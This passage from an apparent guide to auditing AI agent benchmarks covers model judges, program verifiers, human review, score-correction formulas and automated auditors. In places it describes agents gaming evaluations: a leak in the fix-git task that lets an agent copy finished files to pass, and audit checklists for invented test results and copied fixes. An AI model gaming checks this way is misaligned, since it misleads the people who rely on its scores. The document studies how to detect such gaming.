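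Dücker and colleagues then compared four judging systems on these labels. They repeated the comparison on 396 criteria from OpenClaw, a set of 24 personal-assistant tasks that involve sending messages and making calendar entries. All error rates below are for systems running Gemini 3 Flash.

| System | What the judge works from | Errors, banking | Errors, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | A copy of the agent's environment, which it can explore freely | 9.2% | 5.3% |
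| AutoRubric | The agent's trajectory | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from the files that changed | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, inspected in a fixed sequence of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |

Access to the environment made little difference on the banking tasks, where Archipelago's extracted text contained most of the evidence. On OpenClaw, Archipelago made four times as many errors as Gandalf. Most of Archipelago's errors were false failures. It marked about 80 of the 160 criteria that people judged the agents had met as failed. A sent message or a calendar entry may leave no trace in a document, so a judge looking at documents can easily mark completed work as not done.

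The trajectory can also supply that evidence, because it records the tool calls and their results. AutoRubric relied on it and came close to Gandalf on OpenClaw without live access. This only works if the recorded results are true. MedAgentBench's tools report changes to patient records that never happen, and a judge reading only the trajectory would accept those changes as real.

These comparisons are between whole systems, which also differ in their prompts and procedures, and Gandalf is the researchers' own system. In a narrower experiment, the researchers switched Gandalf's specialised data tools on and off and found no clear effect. The F1 score, which combines the share of unmet criteria the judge catches with how often its "unmet" verdicts are right, stayed between 0.873 and 0.881. But the judge could open the agent's files throughout, and those often contained the data the agent had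 looked up. Many criteria also stated the expected value. The extra tools were therefore redundant on these tasks, but the experiment did not measure how much access to the files matters.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner comparison in *AJ-Bench* because they tested the same judge models with and without tools. Their 155 tasks cover web search, file and database work, and office software. With access to tools and the environment, GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. F1 here measures how well a judge identifies correct attempts. A judge that passed everything would score 67 on an evenly balanced set, so even the improved judges are not very good. More reasoning didn't reliably help, as GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at medium effort and 73.8 at high effort.

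A judge with access to the agent's work could also change it. Gandalf starts only after the agent has finished, works on a temporary copy of the files under a separate user account, and has no tools that can alter the agent's work.

### Agreement on the criterion that matters

The last part of the audit compares the judge's verdicts with people's, and the builder should do this separately for each criterion. Suppose people and the judge grade 100 delivery-log reports on ten criteria. Nine are easy, such as whether the report gives a whole number, and the judge matches people on all of them. The tenth is whether the report gives the correct count, 12. People fail 50 reports on it, but the judge passes all 100. The judge then agrees with people on 95% of the 1,000 verdicts but catches none of the wrong counts. Cohen's kappa can also hide the problem if the builder calculates it over all the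 verdicts together.

Real judges are similarly uneven. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,458 criteria with human labels. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding trajectories. The human annotators averaged about the same when scored against the final labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% on the coding trajectories overall but 72.1% on criteria about tool use. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports one criterion on which no judge recognised more than 8 of the 23 failing answers.

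Matching pass rates are even weaker evidence of a judge's accuracy than overall agreement is. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of how computer-use agents recover from errors, people and the judge each passed 29 of 245 cases, but only 22 of those were the same cases. The judge agreed with people 94% of the time, but it failed 7 of the 29 cases that people passed.

Changing the judge can also shift its errors from wrong acceptances to wrong rejections, or the reverse. When Dücker and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1 Sol in Gandalf, the F1 score didn't clearly change, but the new model wrongly accepted about 92 fewer criteria and wrongly rejected 155 more. By their counts, the share of met criteria that the judge accepted fell from 93% to 84%, and the share of unmet criteria that it rejected rose from 86% to 97%. The share of all criteria marked as met would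 drop from 66% to 56%, although the agents' work was identical. Scores from before and after such a change aren't comparable, so a benchmark should keep the same version of its judge and regrade old attempts if it has to switch.

The human sample also needs enough reports that fail the important criterion. If nearly every report gives 12, the builder learns almost nothing about whether the judge would catch a report that gives 19. The builder can fix this by adding the deliberately wrong reports from the test set, but should keep the judge's error rates on them separate from its error rates on real attempts, which may fail in less obvious ways.

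### Choosing between a program and a judge

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a program verifier directly with a model judge. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. People, the program and the judge all applied the same checklists to 120 completed attempts. The program read the application's state, and the judge read the trajectory and chose screenshots to inspect.

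The program matched the human verdict on 113 of the 120 tasks, while the judge matched it on 95. The gap was much smaller on individual checklist items, where the program agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. The difference is larger for whole tasks because one wrong item can change a task's verdict, and tasks in the full benchmark have about seven items each.

Many of the judge's mistakes involved details that are small on the screen. For example, an agent might type two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or format the wrong selection. These errors are hard to see in a screenshot but obvious in the file. The program therefore did better partly because it had better evidence, and a judge that could open the file might have done better than 95.

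The comparison favours the program in two other ways. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks with criteria that code couldn't fully check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes, and they repaired the programs before making the comparison. Before the repairs, the programs agreed with people on about 85% of the same 120 tasks, not far above the judge's 79%.

The researchers found those faults with the help of a language model. They ran an agent on 450 simple tasks, had both the model and the program grade each result, and investigated the 159 tasks where the two disagreed. The program was wrong on 76 of them, and an automatic procedure repaired 68. So a judge that is too inaccurate to decide scores can still help find mistakes in a program.

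A program tends to reject correct answers in forms its author didn't foresee and to miss errors in anything it doesn't check. A judge may pass plausible near misses and fail good work when it can't see the evidence. A program is usually the better choice when the requirement is an exact value or a recorded state. A judge makes more sense for meaning, tone or layout, provided it has passed the tests above.

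Many tasks need both a program and a model judge. In the delivery-log task, the agent could write its count to a file for a program to compare with 12, and the judge would grade only the explanation. If the builder wants only the written report, the judge can copy out the total and a program can compare it with 12. In the WebArena case, the judge would have needed only to extract 45 and 8, and a program would then have added them and rejected the total of 53.

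## Human review, sampling and corrected scores

Someone has to decide which attempts in a labelled test set are correct. A script can't do this for unusual solutions, and a model judge may make the same mistakes as the verifier. The builder therefore needs people to label the attempts, and can use their labels to estimate how far the benchmark's published score is from the true one.

### What needs a person

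*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke et al., 2026) is a benchmark of 56 research tasks that 42 physicists built from their own projects. An agent must submit both numerical results and a paper. A physicist from a nearby field reviews each task, using a checklist that covers the main jobs of a human reviewer. The reviewer checks that the prompt contains nothing a competent researcher should know or work out, and that the rubric describes insight that comes from having done the research. The reviewer also reads at least three agent runs, looking for correct work that failed and wrong work that passed. Fewer than a third of the 182 submitted tasks made it into the benchmark.

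The same questions arise in the delivery-log task. An agent might convert the delivery times to New York time instead of converting the complaint times to Universal Time, and a person can see that this is equally valid. A person also has to judge whether the 11:30 example reveals that the two sets of times are in different time zones, and whether "awareness of time zones" describes the insight.

Some verifier errors are obvious to anyone who reads the attempt. In *MultiVerse*, where agents work with simulated services such as email, a coded check rejected a message postponing a software deployment because it contained the words "deploy tonight".

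### A review procedure

Most builders will have to review a sample, because reviewing everything takes too much time. *Beyond Function Calling* spent 800 hours on its tasks. The sample should include both recorded passes and recorded failures, drawn at random from each group and spread over tasks and models.

Reviewers should see the task, the trajectory and the final state, but not the verifier's verdict or the model's name. A reviewer who knows that a strong model passed may not look very hard for a mistake. Two people review each attempt independently and record only whether it completes the task as written. A third person settles disagreements.

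The builder then reveals the verdict. If the attempt was wrong, or the verdict differs from the reviewers' label, they choose a cause:

| Cause | Example from the delivery-log task |
|---|---|
| Agent error | The agent compared the raw timestamps and reported 19 |
| Verifier error | The agent listed the right orders by complaint time, and the verifier failed it |
| Broken task | The complaint log has lost its header |
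| Unclear | The trajectory breaks off before the agent's last step |

Reviewers should also write down the reason for each verdict. A benchmark builder can act on "the check requires the orders in one sequence" but not on "verifier error" alone.

Hiding a judge's verdict from reviewers takes almost no extra work, and two audits of the same model judge in *MultiVerse* suggest why it is worth doing. The judge decides whether agents followed their instructions. In one audit, reviewers who could see its verdict and explanation found no errors in 100 checks. In the other, a model-assisted review checked 180 verdicts on single rubric items with the recorded verdicts hidden, and an author then examined the 17 disputed or uncertain ones. This review overturned 11 of 90 recorded failures and none of 90 recorded passes. The samples aren't directly comparable, because only five of the 11 errors would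 have changed the judge's verdict on a whole attempt, and the hidden-verdict sample included extra cases of the rarer kinds of instruction.

The audit with visible verdicts also used several stages of review. One person assessed an attempt, another checked that assessment while able to see it, and the two discussed any disagreement. A senior reviewer then examined every supposed verifier error and other flagged cases, about 10% of the trajectories. This arrangement is good at catching wrongly reported verifier errors, but it can easily miss errors that the first person overlooked. It also can't measure how often reviewers would agree independently. A better feature was that the quality-control teams never judged work they would have to correct themselves.

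### Measuring agreement between reviewers

*AgentAbstain* uses paired tasks to test whether agents know when to refuse or ask. Three of its authors reviewed 100 pairs in each of three rounds, first independently and then together. They found broken environments, ambiguous instructions and system prompts that hinted at the expected behaviour. After each round, they fixed the program that generates the tasks and tightened their criteria.

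They then froze the benchmark and rated another sample of 100 pairs. The three reviewers judged 96, 94 and 98 of them well designed, and all three agreed on 89. Yet Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for several reviewers, was only 0.045, barely better than chance. The researchers preferred Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure less sensitive to lopsided labels, which was 0.921.

AC1 and kappa are computed from the same ratings. Two reviewers gave a pair the same label 92.7% of the time on average, but they would have matched 92.3% of the time if each had flagged 4% of pairs at random. AC1 fairly summarizes their agreement that most tasks were good. The low kappa reflects how little they agreed about which tasks were bad. They raised 12 flags in total, and at most one pair received more than one. A builder who wants to find and repair bad tasks should report how often reviewers flagged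 the same pairs alongside any agreement statistic.

The reviewers agreed much more closely about what agents had done. They labeled 200 responses to the same tasks for whether the agent had refused, with a kappa of 0.865. About a third of the labels were refusals. The model judge differed from the reviewers' majority on four responses, labeling each a refusal when the majority had not.

### False failures that take a specialist to find

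You et al. audited all 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra, three on each task. Each task's author explained why the runs had failed, and a team of six physicists checked these explanations against the trajectories and output files. After reading about 60 runs, the team made a list of labels for the recurring problems and applied it to all 168.

The grading wrongly failed nine runs, eight because of the task's design and one because the model judge misapplied the rubric. Counting them as passes raises the pass rate from 14.9% (25 of 168) to 20.2% (34 of 168). If all 25 recorded passes are correct, the grading accepted only 74% of the correct runs (25 of 34).

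In one of these runs, the agent printed the right energy value, but the grading missed it because text extraction dropped the minus sign. In another, correct code hit a run-time error because the task specified too large a grid. A reviewer has to know that the physics is right before blaming the grading. A reviewer without that expertise could also accept flawed work. In one atomic-physics case, agents left a decay process out of their error analysis, which an atomic physicist would notice but a layperson would probably accept.

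All nine corrections raise the score. The team had asked the authors to explain failures, which directs attention away from passes that should have failed.

### Correcting the score

Once reviewers have labelled enough attempts to estimate the acceptance rate a and the rejection rate b, the builder can correct the observed pass rate q. Let p be the true share of correct attempts. The verifier passes a share a of the correct attempts and a share 1 − b of the wrong ones, so

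q = a·p + (1 − b)(1 − p) = (a + b − 1)·p + (1 − b)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

Suppose a verifier passes 40% of all attempts, accepts 85% of correct ones and rejects 95% of wrong ones. Then the share of attempts that are correct is p = (0.40 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.80, or about 0.44. As a check, if 700 of 1,600 attempts are correct, the verifier passes 595 of those and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, for a total of 640, or 40%.

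The same verifier overstates low success rates and understates high ones. An agent that is right 10% of the time scores 13%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 69%. At a true success rate of 25%, the two kinds of error cancel.

The correction becomes unreliable when a + b is close to 1, because it then divides by a number near zero. It can also give impossible scores, such as −2.5% if this verifier passed only 3% of attempts, which could only result from chance or a wrong estimate of b. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a related problem with a judge that monitors transaction agents for faults. When the judge, which was known to miss most kinds of fault, flagged nothing in one batch, no formula could recover the true fault rate without new human labels.

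### Correcting from a sample of recorded verdicts

Reviewers who sample recorded passes and failures separately don't estimate a and b directly. They learn what share of the passes is correct, f, and what share of the failures is correct, g. The true rate is then

p = q·f + (1 − q)·g

If reviewers in the earlier example confirm 93% of the passes and overturn 11% of the failures, p = 0.40 × 0.93 + 0.60 × 0.11, which is again about 0.44.

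A review of failures alone gives g but not f, so it can only raise the score. With g = 0.11, the true rate could be anywhere from 7%, if every pass is false, to 47%, if every pass is correct. The audit of 150 failed computer-use runs therefore can't give a corrected score for its benchmarks.

The main *MultiVerse* audit chose attempts regardless of their verdicts, so it could detect errors in both directions. It covered 200 attempts, ten models and five agent programs:

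| What the judge checked | Wrong work it passed | Correct work it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the database | 5 of 86 | 0 of 114 |
| The final reply | 6 of 38 | 2 of 62 |
| Following instructions | 0 of 47 | 0 of 53 |

Many of these errors did not affect the final result, because the attempt failed another check anyway. Correcting all the errors changed eight results. Six passes became failures and two failures became passes, which lowered the success rate from 44% to 42%. Reviewing only the failures would have found just the two false failures and raised the rate from 44% to 45%.

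This calculation does not correct for errors in the coded checks, which wrongly rejected an estimated 415 of 19,850 attempts (2.1%) in an earlier evaluation. The estimate comes from a language model's review of cases where the coded checks and the database judge disagreed, so it misses any correct attempt that both rejected.

### A confidence interval for a small sample

A corrected score inherits the uncertainty in a and b. Suppose the 85% comes from 34 acceptances among 40 correct attempts, the 95% from 38 rejections among 40 wrong ones, and the 40% from 80 passes in 200 attempts. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of uncertainty:

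variance of p ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·b(1 − b)/m₀ + p²·a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

Here n is the number of scored attempts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct attempts in the labelled set. With their adjustment for small samples, the 95% interval for the corrected score is about 31% to 56%. The uncorrected 40% has a narrower interval, 33% to 47%, but only because it does not account for the verifier's mistakes.

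More agent runs would help only a little, because the builder has only 80 human labels. Even with unlimited runs, the interval would be about 35% to 52%. The builder can get more from further labels by choosing which attempts to label. If only a tenth of attempts are correct, false passes matter most, so about 85% of the labels should go to wrong attempts. Deliberately wrong attempts are convenient to use for this, although real mistakes may be harder for the verifier to catch.

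The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. In FrontierPhysics, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 27.4% of its runs. Treating all 168 runs as independent gives an interval of about 21% to 34%, while resampling whole tasks gives 18% to 37%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines this kind of resampling with the correction. In each of 10,000 repetitions, it redraws whole papers and the classifier's acceptance and rejection rates. A benchmark builder could do the same with tasks in place of papers.

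### How unequal errors change a ranking

If a verifier makes errors at the same rates on every model, the correction rescales all the scores in the same way and doesn't change their order. If the error rates differ between models, a weaker model can score higher than a stronger one. Suppose model A is right 50% of the time and model B 45%, but A often solves tasks in ways the verifier doesn't expect. The verifier accepts 70% of A's correct work and 95% of B's, and rejects 95% of wrong work from both. A then scores 37.5% and B scores 45.5%.

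Applying the same correction to both models would leave B ahead. The builder needs separate acceptance and rejection rates for each model, or at least for models whose scores are close. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of labels across models assumes the judge has the same error rates on all of them. The shares f and g are even less likely to carry over from one model to another, because they also depend on how often each model is right.

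Correcting each condition's score for its own error rates can change a comparison substantially. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer found a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two experimental conditions. This correction reduced the difference to 3.2 points, while scoring with a separate model rater gave 7.0. Another difference in the study would disappear if seven of 600 labels changed.

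The choice of model judge can have a similar effect. When You and colleagues replaced their usual judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra's passes rose from 25 to 26, but Opus's own passes rose from 37 to 44. Nobody had labelled the Opus runs by hand, so Opus may have wrongly passed some of its own runs, or Sol may have wrongly failed some. The missing labels also make the human correction hard to use in a ranking. The correction raises Astra from 25 passes to 34, close to Opus's original 37, but Opus may also have lost passes to faulty grading.

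In *AgentAbstain*, the top two models swapped places under a different judge. With the usual judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1%. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Gemini scored 55.1% and Opus scored 58.8%. The researchers already considered the two models tied.

### When reviewers share a mistake

Two reviewers who both overlook the header in the complaint log will agree that 19 is the right count, and both will be wrong. Lee and colleagues treat human judgment as the truth, so the corrected score would include this mistake, and the confidence interval would not account for it.

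Reviewers who built the benchmark are especially likely to share its author's assumptions. In *AgentAbstain*, the team rated 100 pairs, and then three people from outside the team rated 40 others. The outsiders' votes imply that a majority found three of the 40 pairs flawed, compared with about one of the team's 100. The difference is in the expected direction, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance. The outsiders agreed with one another about which pairs were flawed, with a kappa of 0.866.

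A check by You and colleagues has the same weakness. Their model judge graded the task authors' own papers and manuscripts, which were available for 33 tasks, and gave them an average score of 96.2%. This is good evidence that the rubrics don't require things the original research lacked. It is much weaker evidence that another physicist's approach would score well, since the same person did the research and wrote the rubric.

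At least one reviewer should therefore come from outside the project and work out an answer before seeing the reference solution. Some disputes will remain. Reviewers of *AgentAbstain* agreed less about tasks built on ambiguous instructions, where reasonable people can differ over whether an instruction is ambiguous. Labeling such a task "unclear" is often more accurate than settling the dispute with a third reviewer's vote.

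## Using language models to audit benchmarks

Human reviewers are slow, and those who helped build a benchmark tend to share its author's assumptions. A language model can read all of a task's files for less than a dollar, and it did not help write the reference solution. Several teams have therefore built model auditors, which look for faults in the benchmark rather than in an agent's work. The auditors list suspected faults, and a person still has to decide which ones are real.

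### How an auditor compares a task's files

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced an auditor called BenchGuard. For each task, it gives a model the instruction, the reference solution, the verifier's code and a description of the environment. The model first works out what output the instruction requires. It traces the reference solution line by line, then the verifier, and compares both with the instruction. Next it looks for information missing from the instruction and for environment problems such as an absent software package. Finally, it merges duplicate findings and writes a report.

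The model combines two findings if one repair would resolve both, and splits a finding if someone could repair one part without the other. Each finding cites the relevant file and lines and has a severity, from low to critical, and a confidence between 0 and 1. BenchGuard drops findings with a confidence below 0.3. The confidence is the model's own guess, and Tu and colleagues warn that it isn't calibrated, so a builder can use it to decide which findings to read first but not to judge whether they are correct.

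Findings fall into four categories with 14 subcategories. Three subcategories cover the reference solution, five the verifier, three the instruction and three the environment.

Two faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, show why the auditor needs all the files together. In one task, the instruction specifies ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference solution reads bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv. In the other, the instruction requires a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure, but the verifier searches for names such as "Foscarnet". Each file looks fine on its own, and both tasks had passed several rounds of human review.

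Such an auditor could wrongly flag the delivery-log task for an undocumented assumption, because the reference solution adds five hours and the instruction never mentions time zones. BenchGuard's prompt tells the model to ignore details that an agent can discover from the files, so the header should prevent this false alarm. An auditor that still raised it would probably recommend stating the time difference in the instruction, and a builder who did so would create a prompt leak. None of the 14 subcategories covers leaks. The builder should therefore give the auditor the written claim about what the task tests, and ask whether anything the agent can see reveals the insight.

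### What BenchGuard found

ScienceAgentBench's developers confirmed 12 defects that the BenchGuard team reported. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 10 of them from the task files alone, and 11 when it was also given a program written by an agent. The team found the 12 through its own auditing, so these figures can't show how many other defects BenchGuard missed.

BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a better test. Independent experts had re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 separate issues and ran five models as auditors:

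| Who found the issue | Exact matches out of 24 |
|---|---|
| At least one of the five models | 20 (83.3%) |
| At least two models | 15 (62.5%) |
| At least three models | 11 (45.8%) |
| The best single model | 13 (54.2%) |

All five audits together cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. They produced 383 findings, including duplicates between models. Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 that did not even partially match an expert revision in less than an hour. Most were minor or debatable, but 24 pointed to strong contradictions in five tasks. In one of these tasks, the reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models flagged this problem, which the experts had missed.

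The 83.3% is weak evidence about verifiers. Of the 24 issues, 21 were underspecified instructions and three were errors in the reference answer or the program behind it. None was a leak or a fault in the verifier's code. The figure also depends on which model is used to match findings to issues. Two other models gave 19 and 17 exact matches instead of 20.

*AgentSuite* presents a similar auditor called COBA (component-based benchmark auditing). It combines fixed rules with model review to find mismatches among the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. Checking the tools is useful because a tool may not match its description, like the one in τ²-bench that added data to suspended phone lines. *AgentSuite* reports that COBA closely matches expert reviewers on widely used agent benchmarks.

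### Auto Benchmark Audit and its 25.7%

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) audited benchmarks on a much larger scale in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. In their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, one agent downloads a benchmark and records where each task's files are. A second agent opens the files and looks for faults in the instruction, the environment or the evaluation. This costs about $0.60 per task.

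To rate severity, the auditor imagines giving the prompt alone to five experienced developers. If most could produce a solution that passes, the task has no issue. An issue is minor if they could fill a gap in the prompt with deliberate work, such as consulting a project's history. It is major if expertise can't fill the gap, or if the tests check something other than what the prompt describes. One major finding concerned an MMMU-Pro question about what kind of building a painting was for. The answer key gives "royal palace", but the painting is a fresco Fra Angelico made for a convent in Florence.

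The audit covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged a major issue in 25.7% of them and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

| Domain | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major flag |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and text | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
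| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |

Wang and colleagues link the differences to how complicated the grading is. A mathematics task usually has a numerical answer that a program can check. Safety benchmarks more often rely on rubrics and model judges, and about half of the findings for those benchmarks concern the evaluation.

The 25.7% is the share of tasks that a model flagged, not the share that people confirmed to be faulty. When people checked 56 of the major findings, they judged that 73% identified the exact fault and 91% were at least partly right. With a sample that small, the true value of the 73% figure could be anywhere from about 60% to 83%. The sample came from 12 well-known benchmarks and included no medical or safety benchmarks, although those domains had the highest flag rates.

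The auditor also found a major issue in almost every task in two benchmarks, with 115 of 116 flagged in PrefCleanBench and 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards. A flaw in shared grading code could cause this, or the auditor may have repeated one misunderstanding on every task. The overall rate depends on sampling too, since the audit took only 200 tasks from many of the larger benchmarks. Because the auditor misses real faults and may flag sound tasks, the true share of faulty tasks could be higher or lower than 25.7%.

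### Faults that the auditor missed

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 proposed fixes for 22 tasks without having seen the audit. Wang and colleagues identified 21 faults in these fixes and compared them with the findings of an audit that had also read agents' trajectories. The audit found 14 of the faults exactly (66.7%), or 17 counting partial matches. Sorting the faults by type shows where it did badly:

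| Type of fault | Fixed by the maintainers | Found exactly by the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 10 | 9 |
| Evaluation | 7 | 3 |
| Environment | 4 | 2 |

The auditor seems better at finding unclear instructions than faulty verifiers, though these numbers are small. Of its 24 findings on these tasks, 14 matched a maintainer's fix exactly. This understates its precision if the maintainers left some flaws unfixed. On seven other tasks, people reviewed 11 findings and judged eight to be exactly right.

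One of the missed faults was a leak in a task called fix-git, where the agent has to find website changes in an abandoned git commit and merge them back into the site. The finished files were in a folder that the agent could read, and the verifier checked only the contents of the website's files, so an agent could copy the finished files and pass without looking at the git history. The rubric for Auto Benchmark Audit defines a finding as a gap between what the prompt tells the agent and what the tests require, and it has no category for leaks.

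A much smaller audit of Terminal-Bench 2 did find this leak. Claude Opus 4.5 received each task's instruction, files, reference solution and tests, and rated how well the tests covered the task on a scale of 1 to 5. It gave fix-git a 2, the lowest rating of any task, and gave 14 other tasks a 3. A manual review of these 15 tasks found two false alarms and left three undecided because they needed specialist knowledge. The benchmark's builders had already spent an average of three hours reviewing each task and had used an agent to look for ways to cheat. One leak is weak evidence, but asking a model whether the tests could pass undeserving work seems more likely to expose a leak than asking whether the prompt is fair.

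### What trajectories add

An auditor that reads only files has to guess how an agent will behave. A trajectory can show, for example, that a website has changed since the builder wrote the task, or that the verifier failed a correct answer because its lines were in a different order.

Wang and colleagues audited eight benchmarks with and without trajectories. With trajectories, the share of tasks with a major flag rose by 8.5 percentage points. On average, the file-only audit flagged just 53% of the major issues that the trajectory audit found. But some faults, such as leaks in a test suite, are easier to see in the files, so it makes sense to run both audits.

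An auditor that knows an agent failed might be biased toward blaming the task. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that the trajectory audit also flagged many tasks that the agent had passed, which makes it less likely that the extra flags come only from this bias.

A poor record of an agent's work can make an audit worse. On BIXBench, Tu and colleagues had short summaries of agents' runs instead of their full programs. Adding the summaries raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's exact matches from 11 to 16 but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 13 to 8.

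CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses language models to review trajectories for cheating and broken tasks. It advises starting with "overzealous" reviewers. An early rule might flag every internet search, or every successful solution that differs from the expected one. People then read the flagged passages and narrow the rule. This is sensible because people can dismiss a false alarm after a few minutes of reading, but they may never look at a case that the reviewer missed.

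CAISI's model reviewers became more reliable when they received the intended solution. CAISI also tells them whether the agent passed and gives them examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It combines verdicts from several models and uses their disagreements to find unclear rules. It stores human labels so that it can test each new version of the reviewer on old cases.

For the delivery-log task, a first rule could flag every passing run in which the agent mentions time zones before opening the complaint log. A careful agent might do this out of habit, but if it happens in most passing runs, the builder should search the prompt and tools for a leak.

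Some benchmarks make trajectory review part of every evaluation. In *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of coding conversations, an audit agent applies a 13-item checklist after each run. The items include leaked tests, invented test results and fixes copied from the project's later history. After each batch, people read trajectories and add rules for new problems, which takes about one working day. A flag doesn't automatically invalidate a score. For example, the score can stand if the system blocked an attempt to cheat, though the auditor still records the attempt.

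### What happens to scores without the flagged tasks

Wang and colleagues recalculated public leaderboards after removing the tasks that the trajectory audit had flagged. On SWE-bench Verified, removing tasks with major flags raised the top system's score from 79.2% to 84.1%, and removing those with minor flags as well raised it to 90.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2, removing both kinds raised the top score from 82.2% to 90.8%.

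The top system on each benchmark kept its place, but the order below it changed. When Wang and colleagues removed both kinds of flagged task from SWE-bench Verified, one system fell from fifth place to thirteenth and another rose from fifteenth to seventh. Only two percentage points had separated fifth place from fifteenth, so a small change in score could move a system several places. When they removed only the tasks with major flags, most systems moved by no more than two places.

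The higher scores don't prove that the flagged tasks were faulty. Removing any group of tasks that agents usually fail will raise the average, even if every task is sound. A useful control would remove the same number of equally hard tasks that the auditor had not flagged. If the rankings changed just as much, the auditor's choice of tasks would explain little of the change.

### Five ways an audit can go wrong

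Faulty software can make an audit produce a false result. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied audits that edit a benchmark's questions and check whether a model's score responds as it should, much as the paired test does. They used two small models and five safety benchmarks, and recorded the mistakes in their own software. The last column below shows how a builder could make a similar mistake with the delivery-log task.

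| Failure | What happened in the study | A similar mistake in the paired test |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that change nothing | The software edited a field that the scoring prompt never used | The builder adds the time-zone sentence to a file, but the agent receives an old copy |
| Faulty answer extraction | A text pattern could read only 44% of one model's answers, and the rest counted as wrong | The hint leads agents to write longer replies, and the verifier can't find the number |
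| Unfaithful scoring | A score of 0.99 looked like fairness but meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype | The metadata lists 19 as the correct count, so agents that miss the insight pass |
| Broken pairing | The uncertainty calculation treated an original question and its edited version as unrelated | The builder combines several tasks and ignores which runs belong to the same one |
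| Misread metric | An unchanged score could mean a fair model or a broken benchmark | A small difference could mean a leak or an agent that notices the clocks unaided |

These mistakes can occur without causing a crash or an obviously wrong number. Li and colleagues introduced one while fixing another. Their new scoring code checked only the 50 most likely next words or word fragments, which for most questions included neither of the two possible answers. As a result, changes to format and wording appeared to have exactly zero effect. The researchers found the problem only when they inspected the raw output behind the scores.

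They recommend publishing a record of each such mistake, with the misleading result, the fix and how much the numbers changed. Their study is too small to show how common the five failures are. It also doesn't cover auditors that read a task's files, though these can clearly fail in similar ways, for instance if the software gives the auditor an outdated verifier.

### Testing the auditor

The most direct way to test an auditor is to give it some tasks whose faults the builder knows and some sound ones. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) shows why the sound ones are essential. It tested model judges on mathematical descriptions of optimisation problems, some of which the researchers had deliberately altered. One judge flagged 87.1% of the altered descriptions but also 53.3% of the correct ones. Another, which combined five votes, flagged 93.2% of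 the altered descriptions and 11.7% of the correct ones. If one benchmark task in ten were faulty and the same rates applied, only about 15% of the first judge's flags would be right, compared with 47% of the second's.

Planted faults tend to be easier to find than natural ones. In *VeriLoop* (2026), a study of automated research, every model auditor caught all five planted faults every time, but Claude Sonnet missed one of the two natural faults in all six repeats. A test of a model auditor should therefore include real faults from the benchmark's past, such as those the Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers fixed.

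A second model can try to refute each finding before a person reads it. In UserSWE, a model from a different company similarly reviews each of the judge's decisions and can rewrite it. Wu and colleagues report that the reviewers rewrote 40.9% of decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62.4% of those it reviewed and Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25.4%. The two models were checking each other's work, so the gap could arise because GPT-5.6 Sol is a stricter reviewer or because Claude Opus 5 is a weaker judge. The rewritten decisions were also not necessarily wrong.

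Adding more reviewers doesn't always help. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which uses teams of models to find software flaws, describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some of them instructed to attack the finding, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent security flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. According to the paper, a single empirical test, rather than tougher reviewers, exposed this error, the method's most instructive failure.

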